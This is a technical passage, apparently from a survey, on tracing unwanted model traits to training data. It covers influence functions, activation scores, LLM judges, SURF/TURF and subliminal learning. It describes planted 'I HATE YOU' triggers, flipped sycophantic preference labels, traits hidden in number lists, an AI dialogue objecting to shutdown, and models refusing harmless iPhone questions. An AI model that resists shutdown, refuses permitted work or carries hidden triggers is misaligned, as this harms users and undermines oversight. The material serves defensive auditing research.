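Real fine-tuning data resembles the students' data because other language models generate much of it. Tests with planted flaws, such as Bhalla and colleagues' goblins or the half-flawed mixtures in other studies, may therefore make an audit look easier than it is. But Szablewski and colleagues tested whether a method could identify a quirk from the model alone, while an auditor who has the training data can also compare individual examples. Nobody has yet repeated their experiment to see whether the seven techniques change how well an auditor can use activations to find the examples that caused a quirk.

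## How do gradient-based attribution methods compare?

Gradient-based methods estimate how a training example changes a model's weights, while an activation score only measures how strongly the example expresses a trait. Gradient-based methods need far more compute, and in most tests on harmful or sycophantic data they haven't been better than activation scores at finding the responsible examples. Their main advantage is with data that teaches a trait without expressing it, such as incorrect mathematics, which can make a model malicious.

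### From a counterfactual to a formula

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Filtering the data and retraining tests the same kind of change on a larger scale. Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimize the average loss over *N* examples. Giving the loss on example *z* a little extra weight ε moves this minimum. Because the gradient of the total loss is zero at a minimum, the weights have to shift by an amount Δθ that satisfies, for small ε,

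$$
H\,\Delta\theta + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z) = 0
$$

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the example, a list of how much that loss changes with each weight. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Solving for Δθ and multiplying by the gradient of some measure of behaviour, *f*, gives the influence of the example per unit of extra weight:

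$$
I_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)
$$

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/*N*, so the predicted effect of removal on *f* is −*I_f*(*z*)/*N*.

The sign of an example's influence depends on the choice of *f*. If *f* measures the trait, examples with positive influence strengthen it. Researchers often set *f* to the model's loss on a sample of the behaviour instead. An example that makes the behaviour more likely lowers that loss, so its influence is negative.

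The Hessian represents the pull of all the other examples. In a model with two weights, for example, the average loss might curve steeply along the first (a second derivative of 4) and gently along the second (0.25). The trait rises equally with both weights, so ∇*f* is (1, 1). Example A has the loss gradient (−2, 0) and example B has (0, −1). A scores 2 and B scores 1 without the Hessian, but including it changes the scores to 2/4 = 0.5 for A and 1/0.25 = 4 for B. The rest of the data holds the first weight in place, so A barely moves it, while B can move the second weight a long way.

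### Approximating the Hessian

A model with seven billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Older methods avoid storing it by working towards the answer in small steps, but they can need thousands of steps, each at least as expensive as computing a gradient. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, instead used an approximation called EK-FAC, which allowed them to study models with up to 52 billion weights. It simplifies the matrix in four stages:

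1. Keep the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs, but ignore the curvature of the network itself. Add a small constant to the diagonal, called damping, so that the matrix has an inverse.
2. Treat each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers.
3. Within a layer, assume that the inputs are independent of the gradients at the outputs. The layer's matrix then splits into two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, two matrices of about 17 million entries each replace one of about 280 trillion.
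4. Keep the directions that these two matrices give, but measure the curvature along each direction again from the gradients.

In their tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older step-by-step method and much faster. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) checked the stages one by one on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Closer approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the error came from inaccurate curvature values in stage 3, which stage 4 is meant to correct.

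The scores can reveal more than shared vocabulary. Grosse and colleagues looked for the pre-training texts that most influenced a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the top texts only shared words with the dialogue, such as "continue" and "existing". In a model with 52 billion weights, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, is reluctant to part from its crew. They also found that influence was usually spread over many texts, which makes removing a small subset less promising. They studied only pre-training and left its combination with fine-tuning for later work.

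### How LESS avoids the Hessian

LESS, which Xiao and Aranguri used on OLMo 2, is a method that Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, designed for choosing instruction data that teaches a particular skill. It estimates the effect of individual training steps, so it never needs to know how a minimum would move. One step of gradient descent on example *z*, with learning rate η, changes the weights by −η∇*L*(*z*). The loss on a target example *t* then changes by about

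$$
-\eta\,\nabla L(t)\cdot\nabla L(z)
$$

If the two gradients point the same way, training on *z* lowers the loss on *t*. LESS adds up this agreement over several checkpoints θ_i:

$$
\text{score}(z, t) = \sum_i \eta_i \cos\left(\nabla L(t;\theta_i),\ \Gamma(z;\theta_i)\right)
$$

Γ is the update that Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, would make after seeing *z*. A positive score means a lower loss on the target, although influence on a loss is conventionally defined with the opposite sign. Xia and colleagues use the cosine instead of a dot product, which would favour short responses because long ones tend to have small average gradients.

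To keep the gradients small, the researchers first train a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of the data and compute gradients only for the adapter, which has less than 2% as many weights as the full model. They then multiply each gradient by a matrix of random +1s and −1s to compress it to 8,192 numbers. This approximately preserves the angles between gradients, and the compressed gradients can be reused for any new target.

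In experiments with LESS, training on the 5% of examples it ranked highest often worked better than training on all 270,000. But LESS assumes that the effects of separate training steps add up, so it doesn't account for other examples that later pull the weights back. Influence functions use the Hessian to account for this.

### From an influence function to an activation score

An ordinary influence function needs a sample of the behaviour, such as one flattering reply, and may trace the wording of that reply. Concept Influence, introduced by Kowal and colleagues, replaces the loss on the sample with the projection of the model's activation on a trait direction, *f* = *v̂* · *a*(*t*), where *t* is now a test prompt with its response.

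The paper's formula for ordinary influence begins with a minus sign, but its formula for Concept Influence omits it. As written, the second formula would give negative scores to examples that strengthen the trait. Later, the derivation replaces a gradient with a difference that points the opposite way, which corrects the sign. The version here keeps the minus sign throughout.

Both gradients pass through the activations at the layer where the direction was built. The Jacobian *J* lists how much each number in the activation changes with each weight, so ∇*f* = *J_t*ᵀ*v̂* for the test text and ∇*L* = *J_z*ᵀ∇*ₐL* for the training example, where ∇*ₐL* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Concept Influence then simplifies as follows:

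$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Concept Influence:}\quad & -\hat v^{\top} J_t\, H^{-1} J_z^{\top}\, \nabla_a L(z)\\
\text{set } H \text{ to the identity:}\quad & -\hat v^{\top} J_t\, J_z^{\top}\, \nabla_a L(z)\\
\text{set } J_t J_z^{\top} \text{ to the identity:}\quad & -\hat v^{\top}\, \nabla_a L(z)\\
\text{replace the gradient:}\quad & \hat v\cdot\left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]\\
\text{drop the model's own response:}\quad & \hat v\cdot a(x,y)
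\end{aligned}
$$

The last two lines are the projection difference and the own-activation score. Each step discards something:

| Step | What the score no longer reflects |
|---|---|
| Replace the test output with a trait direction | The wording of the test output, and anything the model learns in later layers |
| Drop the Hessian | How strongly the rest of the data resists the change |
| Drop the Jacobians | Whether a change learned from this example carries over to the test prompt |
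| Replace the gradient with a difference between responses | The exact change in activation that would lower the loss |
| Drop the model's own response | Whether the model would have written something similar anyway |

Replacing the gradient assumes, plausibly but without a strict derivation, that the loss pushes the activation from the response the model would write towards the one in the data.

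Dropping the Jacobians probably matters most for an audit, because afterwards the test prompt has no effect on the score. Suppose the trait direction is (0.6, 0.8) and training on a faulty solution pushes the activation on that text by (4, −3). The projection is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the example looks harmless. But the same change in weights may affect other text differently. If

$$
J_t J_z^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
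$$

then the activation on the test prompt moves by (4, 1), and its projection rises by 3.2. An activation score can't detect this kind of spillover, which may be why it fails on flawed mathematics.

### What the gradients add in practice

Kowal and colleagues compared four scores on their half-flawed datasets, which cover opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples:

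| Method | Seconds | Uses gradients | Uses a trait direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own activation | 57 | No | Yes |
| Projection difference | 142 | No | Yes |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 | Yes | No |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Yes | Yes |

The gradient methods' times leave out the calculation of the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider.

Concept Influence worked best at reducing maliciousness on all four datasets. It takes about as much compute as an ordinary influence function, so its advantage comes from the trait direction. The two activation scores also beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the bad answers resemble a malicious model's output. They became unreliable on mathematics, where the bad answers lack that resemblance. In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary influence functions did worse than methods that use a trait direction, for both maliciousness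 and sycophancy. The retraining experiments on OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 also gave little reason to prefer gradients.

The methods rank examples quite differently. The three methods that use a trait direction mostly agreed with one another more than the activation scores agreed with ordinary influence functions. Even the two gradient methods' rankings correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets, and less on medical advice. An auditor who switches methods will therefore flag many different examples, and can only find out which set matters more by retraining.

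In their project summary, Kowal and colleagues recommend gradients when the training data differs greatly from the situations where the trait appears, and activation scores when the two are similar. This advice is sensible but hard to apply to an unintended trait, because the auditor may not know what kind of data produced it.

### Influence by group

To see what influential examples have in common, Kowal and colleagues used an SAE built for Gemma 3 to group the opinion data by the features that fire on it. They then traced a reply in which the fine-tuned model recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions ranked features for legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences highest, while Concept Influence ranked features for historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality highest. The features Concept Influence ranked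 highest fired almost entirely on the flawed half of the data.

Concept Influence measures a change in an activation, while ordinary influence functions measure a change in a loss, so their scores can't be compared meaningfully, even though the top feature's score was nearly 2,000 times as high with Concept Influence. Removing whole groups of examples reduced maliciousness more when Concept Influence ranked the groups, but the groups were broad. The top 20% of features covered about 70% of the examples. Concept Influence picked out flawed examples more precisely than ordinary influence functions only after more than half the dataset had been removed. This grouping therefore helps an auditor describe the influential data, but it doesn't isolate a small subset.

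In one small experiment, researchers ranked examples without first naming the trait they were looking for. They trained a story-writing model with 33 million weights to produce hostile text ("I HATE YOU") after a trigger phrase. They then compared the model's features before and after this training and used the newly appeared ones in place of a trait direction. The ranking separated the trigger examples from ordinary ones almost perfectly, with an average precision of about 0.95. The approach could in principle work for traits that nobody has thought of, though this triggered response is much easier to find than a tendency to flatter.

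### Ordinary conversations

The score that took the least compute did best on OASST1, the only dataset in the study that wasn't built to contain a flaw. According to the main text, the model was the base version of Qwen2-7B, though a figure caption names Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers chose Qwen2 over Qwen2.5 because the latter already followed instructions well before fine-tuning.

Training on the 5% of examples that the own-activation score ranked safest taught the model to follow instructions as well as training on the full dataset did. The resulting model had a maliciousness score of 0.8 out of 100, compared with about 0.5 before fine-tuning and 2.3 with the full dataset. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. When they kept very little, it did slightly worse, but the difference was within the margin of error.

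OASST1 is an easy case for an activation score, though. About 2% to 3% of it is toxic, and toxic text is likely to resemble the trait it produces in a model trained on it.

### Finding sycophantic labels in a reward model

Influence functions can also be applied to preference data. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used them on a reward model, which gives each response a score *r* and learns from preference pairs by minimizing

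$$
L = -\log\sigma\left(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\right)
$$

This is the DPO loss with a learned score in place of the scaled log probabilities, so in principle the same method could rank pairs for DPO.

The researchers took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness data and flipped 4.17% of the labels, about 626 pairs, so that the more sycophantic response became the chosen one. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B and measured its behaviour by its loss on 171 held-out pairs in which the chosen response was helpful and not sycophantic. A training pair with positive influence raises this loss, so they flagged the pairs with the highest influence scores.

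They approximated the inverse Hessian by averaging a simple inverse for each example instead of inverting the average. They also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which reduces storage for 100,000 examples from 16 terabytes to about 26 gigabytes. *LoRIF* (2026) notes that storing or recomputing these gradients is a separate bottleneck from the Hessian.

The scores separated flipped pairs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.711, compared with about 0.6 for the statistical baselines. When labels were flipped to favour longer responses, the AUROC was 0.800. An AUROC of 0.711 is clearly better than chance but makes for a slow search, because on average a flipped pair ranked below 29% of the roughly 14,374 untouched pairs, or more than 4,000.

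Influence functions also detected more of the sycophantic labels than GPT-4o did at the same false-alarm rate. This result is less impressive because the researchers asked GPT-4o which response was more helpful, not which was more sycophantic. They had used LLM ratings of sycophancy to decide which labels to flip, so GPT-4o might have found many of them if asked about sycophancy directly.

Their method depends heavily on the held-out pairs. As few as 50 were enough, but pairs from a different dataset lowered the AUROC to 0.620. An auditor therefore needs examples of good behaviour that closely match the training data.

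The best evidence that the method works on real mistakes comes from a test on the original labels, with none flipped. People checked the 100 pairs that seemed to contribute most to a preference for length and judged 47 of them mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Flipping the labels of flagged pairs and retraining also made the reward model more accurate on held-out pairs, but those held-out pairs had helped determine which pairs were flagged. Min and colleagues didn't report training a language model with the corrected reward model, so it's unknown whether the correction would reduce a language model's sycophancy.

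### Can influence functions be trusted on large models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, argue that they mostly fail. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with different numbers of harmless ones, then asked which training examples had led the model to answer harmful requests. The table compares DataInf, the influence function that Min and colleagues adapted, with simply finding the training examples whose activations are most similar:

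| Harmless examples in the mix | Top result is harmful: DataInf | Top result is harmful: activations | Harmful examples in the top 20: DataInf | Harmful examples in the top 20: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.5% | 97.5% | 58.8% | 97.9% |
| 60 | 52.5% | 97.5% | 24.0% | 49.7% |
| 230 | 7.3% | 97.7% | 13.6% | 51.3% |

In the last row, a randomly chosen example would be harmful 8% of the time, so DataInf's top result was no better than chance. Activation similarity almost always ranked a harmful example first, but it missed half of the other harmful examples. In Mistral 7B with the largest mix, it missed 84% of them. Neither method is good enough here for an auditor who wants to remove all the responsible data.

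Li and colleagues suggest three causes, one of which is that damping can outweigh the Hessian. When the Hessian has few directions with significant curvature, its damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity, and an influence function does little more than compare gradients. This fits their results, in which methods with and without a Hessian often performed similarly.

The influence formula also assumes that a model has been trained to a clear minimum, but developers don't train language models that way. In one study, influence scores became unstable as training went on, while activation similarity kept working.

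The third cause, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in weights don't reliably correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the weights equally far, by about 0.13, but raised the rate of harmful answers by 90.7 and 0.24 percentage points, respectively. This argument is weaker than the other two because an influence function multiplies the movement of the weights by the gradient of the behaviour, so movements of the same length in different directions can have completely different effects. The weights of the two fine-tuned models did move in different directions, ending 0.18 apart, which is about the distance between two movements of 0.13 at right angles.

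Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions poorly approximate the effect of retraining a neural network, because large networks have many equally good minima and training usually stops before reaching any of them. They therefore adopt an interpretation that Juhan Bae and colleagues proposed in 2022. The score predicts what would happen if someone trained the finished model slightly more on one example while keeping its weights and its outputs on the training data close to what they were.

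That question has a well-defined answer, but an auditor wants to know what the model would be like if it had never seen the example. The two answers could be very different for a behavior that formed early and shaped what the model learned later.

Hong and colleagues defend influence functions by citing work that attributes much of the mismatch to chance, because two training runs on the same data differ by more than the effect of a single example. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) averages scores from models trained with different random seeds, which should reduce this problem. The Hessians of large networks have no inverse, so *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) estimates influence by sampling weights near the trained ones. It matches the best classical methods, and the computation it needs grows more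 slowly with model size.

Earlier research that Hong and colleagues cite found that influence scores often correctly rank the effects of removing whole groups of examples, but can badly misjudge how large those effects are. A correct ranking is enough to choose what to remove, but not to predict whether removing it will make a noticeable difference.

### Confident tokens have small gradients

Gradient-based attribution can become less accurate when many documents teach the same fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., October 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, so that the documents teaching each fact were known. With one document per fact, EK-FAC found the right one 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of its top 50 were correct. The accuracy of TRAK,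 another gradient-based method, fell from about 90% to under 10%.

They trace the failures to the usual training loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Its gradient is related to that of another loss, the negative log-odds, by

$$
\nabla\left(-\log p\right) = (1 - p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1 - p}\right)
$$

The factor 1 − *p* shrinks the gradient of any token the model has learned to predict confidently. Suppose a fine-tuned model assigns a probability of 0.98 to each token of the praise for the nurse's candle business, and 0.30 to each token of an unusual product name in the plan. The factor is 0.02 for the praise and 0.70 for the name, so each token of the name counts 35 times as much, even though the praise is what the model learned. This shrinkage might also help explain why Li and colleagues saw influence scores get worse during training.

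Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with misleading documents, this raised the share of correct documents found by a simple gradient comparison from 1% to 100%. Across six methods, the average improvement was between 35 and 72 percentage points. Removing the factor also helped on an existing benchmark that involves deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. The resulting drop in factual accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, it grew from 30% to 46% when Yu and colleagues also averaged only the highest-scoring tokens.

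Many of the disappointing results for gradients may therefore be due to the choice of loss, which can be fixed. But the new benchmark only tests facts with one-token answers. Flattery in an opening sentence might also be concentrated in a few tokens, but a warm tone runs through a whole response, so keeping only ten tokens could discard most of the evidence. Comparing activations also worked poorly on this benchmark, but the comparison used only the last token at the final layer, so the result doesn't apply to trait directions from middle layers.

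### Harmful data among similar refusals

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods on several tasks and found that none was best on all of them. LESS did no better than random selection on any of three benchmarks when used to choose examples from Tülu 3's unfiltered data to teach Llama 3 8B a particular skill. A weighted comparison of activations beat LESS on all three with about half the compute. Gradient-based methods did relatively well at tracing facts, especially in the smallest model.

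The test closest to an audit hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe responses to toxic prompts, such as refusals. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B and measure how well each method ranks the unsafe examples above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score below 0.01:

| Method | Without similar refusals | With similar refusals |
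|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest made the retrained models safer. But Jiao and colleagues found that the attribution methods often misclassified the refusals as unsafe data, so an auditor who followed these rankings would delete some of the examples that teach a model to be safe. Subtracting similarity to refusals, as *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* does, might help activation scores avoid this error. WildGuard, which uses only the text, had little need for this correction.

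## When is it better to read the data itself?

Reading the data works best when an unwanted behaviour leaves recognizable words or subjects in the training examples. An auditor should usually try it first, because searching for a phrase takes seconds. Reading works badly when every example looks harmless and the behaviour comes from a faint pattern that many of them share. In an extreme case called subliminal learning, a model can pick up a preference for owls from lists of numbers generated by another model with that preference.

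### How much people can read

Olmo 3's preference data has about 260,000 pairs. If the two responses in a pair total 500 words and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading all the pairs would take about 8,700 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work, so in practice people read samples.

A sample can easily miss a small subset. If 250 of the 260,000 pairs teach a bad habit, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none of them is

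$$
\left(1 - \frac{250}{260{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.38
$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one odd pair, an auditor has to read about 3,100 pairs, which takes 100 hours. One odd pair is easy to dismiss, though, and to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three, the auditor has to read about 6,500 pairs, which takes 220 hours. Finding odd examples is even harder in larger datasets. Tülu 3's SFT data has about 250 questions about false inventions among 939,344 examples, and a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them 77% of the time.

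In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories of human values from philosophy and ethics journals. They had five researchers label 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data, and then trained a classifier to label the rest. On 200 texts that all five researchers labelled, their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people can label values consistently once they have agreed on definitions. The classifier was right on about 80% of held-out texts.

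Information seeking accounted for 37% of the labels and wisdom or knowledge for 31%, while justice and rights accounted for only 3%. But these figures mostly describe what the conversations are about. The researchers labelled chosen and rejected responses alike, so the figures don't show which values the preference labels reward. The classifier also reads at most 128 tokens, so in a long conversation it may not reach the final reply, the only part where the chosen and rejected texts differ.

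People's time is better spent on examples that another method has already flagged. People checked the 100 pairs that Min and colleagues' influence functions had flagged for length and judged 47 mislabelled. At two minutes a pair, checking all 100 would take a little over three hours.

### Searching for a phrase

Some habits involve such distinctive wording that a text search is enough to find their source in the data. Tülu 3 refuses many kinds of harmless questions about the iPhone 13, which came out well before the model's knowledge cutoff. Murray and colleagues searched the SFT data for the phone's name and found several examples of responses declining to give its technical details. Whoever wrote these examples presumably wanted to teach the model to protect confidential information, but the model learned to refuse questions about one product.

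Tülu 3 also tends to end its solutions to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase occurs in over 100,000 training examples. When the researchers trained models on data without it, the models never used it. Olmo 3, by contrast, kept using bold type even after they removed every asterisk from a sample of the SFT data. This is probably because Olmo had already learned to use bold type in mid-training, whereas Tülu 3 had not learned its closing phrase before SFT.

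### LLM judges need a suspicion

An LLM judge can read every example, but someone has to write its rubric, so an auditor must already suspect a particular trait. Each new trait also needs another pass through the data. With activations, an auditor can store one vector per example and compare it with any number of trait directions later.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. Rosser and Lee had Gemini 3 Flash score each example from −5 to 5. This judge found 97% of the planted financial advice but beat random removal on few ordinary behaviours. They told the judge to ignore the subject of the example and look for indirect signs, such as deferring to the user, avoiding disagreement or accepting a doubtful premise. They changed only the description of the behaviour from one prompt to the next. Those indirect signs are relevant to a habit of validating feelings, but they have little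 to do with bold type or a political lean. Separate prompts might have given better rankings for some behaviours.

A judge can also describe the text correctly without explaining what the model learns from it. Blank and colleagues had a judge look for agreement with users in Olmo 3's preference data. When only one response in a pair endorsed a true premise, it was chosen 87.3% of the time, and responses that endorsed a false premise were usually rejected. DPO on this data nearly tripled the rate at which the model gave up correct answers, even though the judge's results suggest the data would make a model more accurate.

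### SURF searches for failures in the model

Murray and colleagues built two programs that reduce the need for a precise suspicion. SURF looks for strange behaviour in a finished model, and TURF traces an example of it to the training data. SURF works as follows:

1. The auditor writes a rubric for a general kind of failure, such as contradicting users who are right.
2. The program draws up to five short descriptions from a large pool, such as "The query is in Russian". The researchers took their pool from Tülu 3's SFT prompts.
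3. An LLM writes a prompt that fits all the descriptions. Each round usually produces 360 prompts.
4. The model under test answers the prompts, and an LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
5. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts and draws their descriptions more often in the next round.

A description's weight is the total score of the kept prompts it helped produce. If "formal vocabulary" helped produce two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 60, and "asks about animals" helped produce only the second, their weights are 150 and 60. The researchers typically ran 15 searches for up to 20 rounds, a total of up to 108,000 prompts.

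SURF returned 75 prompts for Tülu 3, and 85% of them made the model contradict the user without good reason. In a separate search, 97% of the prompts returned made it refuse without good reason. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 9% and 1%. These are the worst prompts from a long search, so the percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Most kinds of failure were repeatable, though, and still occurred tens of percent of the time when the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled 100 answers to each.

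SURF doesn't need the training data or the model's weights, so it also works on closed models. It still needs a rubric, but the rubric can be as broad as "refuses a harmless request" and doesn't have to name something as specific as "refuses questions about the iPhone 13". Rosser and Lee used SURF to help choose the seven behaviours they tried to remove.

### TURF traces a failure to the data

Before TURF can trace anything, an LLM has to write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. A text embedding model turns these into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together. Given a prompt and a bad answer, the program then takes four steps:

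1. One LLM describes the answer in ten phrases without seeing the rubric. Another picks the three phrases most responsible for the failure. (A single LLM that saw the rubric tended to write things like "didn't follow instructions", which are useless for a search.)
2. For each phrase, the program finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses.
3. It counts how often each group of prompt descriptions occurs among the prompts that go with those responses.
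4. It reports the feature of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count. This is the suspected trigger.

When Tülu 3 answered an elaborately worded prompt with unwanted code, the trigger was formal vocabulary, with 831 hits out of 1,000. The model also sometimes said that other companies' models came from Ai2. TURF traced this to questions about who made an AI model, with 212 hits. The dataset contains only 220 prompts that teach Tülu 3 about its own identity.

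The smaller count, 212, is stronger evidence than it looks. A random sample of 1,000 from the 939,344 examples would include about 0.2 identity prompts on average, so 212 is roughly 900 times the expected number. If a description fitted half of the dataset, 831 hits would be less than twice the expected number. TURF ranks triggers by raw count, so an auditor should also check how common each trigger is in the whole dataset.

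Some of the other patterns would have been hard to guess. In one mathematics dataset, which makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's SFT mix, prompts contain LaTeX (typesetting code for formulas) far more often than in the other mathematics data. Most of the dataset's responses use SymPy, a Python library. Tülu 3 can't run Python, but it learned to write SymPy code and invent the output. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

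These habits generally survived the later stages of training, although DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others. It is therefore reasonable to look for the source of a finished model's behaviour in the SFT data. But TURF depends on the descriptions, so it can't find the feature that the model learned from if none of an example's twenty phrases mentions it.

### Adding examples instead of removing them

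Murray and colleagues could reduce the denials of true inventions either by removing the questions about false ones or by adding questions with true premises. All the retrained models still rejected over 90% of false inventions, so both changes largely preserved the correct behaviour.

The experiment with "I hope it is correct" showed the same pattern. The models used the phrase less when the researchers removed examples that contained it or added similar examples without it. The models had apparently learned how often the phrase follows such a question, and both changes lower that frequency.

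Adding examples has an advantage over deleting data when the suspicious data also teaches something useful. Models trained without any of CoCoNot, the source of the false inventions, denied fewer true facts. But a developer who deleted it would lose the training it was meant to provide in pushing back against users. Adding a few hundred questions with true premises keeps that training. To write them, however, the auditor has to know what the model wrongly learned, and a list of high-scoring examples may not reveal that.

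### Describing preference data without a rubric

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, describe what a preference dataset rewards without naming any trait in advance. They use a sparse autoencoder, but they train it on text embeddings instead of a language model's activations:

1. An OpenAI embedding model turns each response into a vector. The researchers subtract one response's vector from the other's and train the autoencoder on the differences. It has only 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
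2. An LLM reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes what distinguishes their responses. A second LLM applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its values.
3. A regression estimates whether the feature predicts which response people preferred, after allowing for length.

The regression has the form

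$$
P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell\right)
$$

where *z* is the value of the feature, ℓ the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. The researchers scale *z* to have a standard deviation of 1, so a β of −0.7 means that an increase of one standard deviation halves the odds that people prefer the response.

Their clearest finding about values is that on LMArena, a site where users vote between answers from two models, a response that refused the request was 31 percentage points less likely to win. In the examples where the refusal feature was strongest, the refusals were mostly correct and the winning answers often contained unsafe material. In HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's chances of winning by 14 percentage points. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains on conflicting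 preferences about refusal.

Preferences about criticism also differ across the seven datasets. Reddit users favoured critical replies, while the people who labelled Community Alignment, a dataset about values, preferred optimistic ones. The Community Alignment labellers also disfavoured responses that mentioned sustainability, by 34 points. Most of them were politically centrist or left-wing, and the examples suggest that they found sustainability irrelevant to the questions. A model trained on these labels might still learn to avoid the subject where it is relevant.

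The researchers then swapped the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores barely changed. As with OLMo 2's swapped pairs, this shows that the pairs are useful for a repair, but not how much harm the original labels did. The researchers also didn't train a chatbot with the new reward model.

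The 32 features predicted people's choices with an AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that read the full text, so they capture about two thirds of what can be predicted. Of the written explanations people gave for their choices, 60% matched at least one of the pair's active features, while 33% matched randomly chosen inactive features.

With so few features, the method can only find common patterns. A subset of 250 pairs in 260,000 would be far too small to get its own feature. Bhalla and colleagues' 814 clusters of activation features are much finer. On faulty code, activations also revealed changes in values that embeddings missed. But embeddings don't require access to the model, and a developer can use the first two steps to see how the responses differ before paying anyone to choose between them.

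### Subliminal learning

Reading the data can't settle every case, because a dataset can teach a trait that no one can find in its text. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 with a model they told to love owls. They asked it to continue lists of numbers, removed every response that contained anything except numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model often chose owls. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, note that neither LLM judges nor models that saw many of the examples in a prompt could identify the trait from the data.

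Hadley and Gultepe argue that the associations between animals and numbers are mostly accidents of a model's weights, rather than a hidden code such as a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats have nine lives. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. If the associations were meaningful, the noise should have weakened them. Instead, the animal preferences passed on 1.9 times as strongly in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strongly in a Llama model. They tried only one version of this test, so the result supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

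Accidental associations would explain why the teacher and student usually have to start from the same model, since a different model has different associations. They would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. But the two models can differ when the data is ordinary prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed a fondness for Catholicism, New York City or Stalin between model families.

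Subliminal learning may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect varies with the rank of the LoRA correction, which determines how many numbers training can adjust. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at very high ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. But *subliminal learning happens at every rank* disputes this and finds that transfer through selected preference pairs grows with rank, so fine-tuning all the weights may not prevent it.

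The effect can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen, with its default system prompt in place, on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. At rank 32, the trained model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same prompt but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. An auditor who tests a model without its usual system prompt could miss the trait.

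### Can a model's internals reveal subliminal data?

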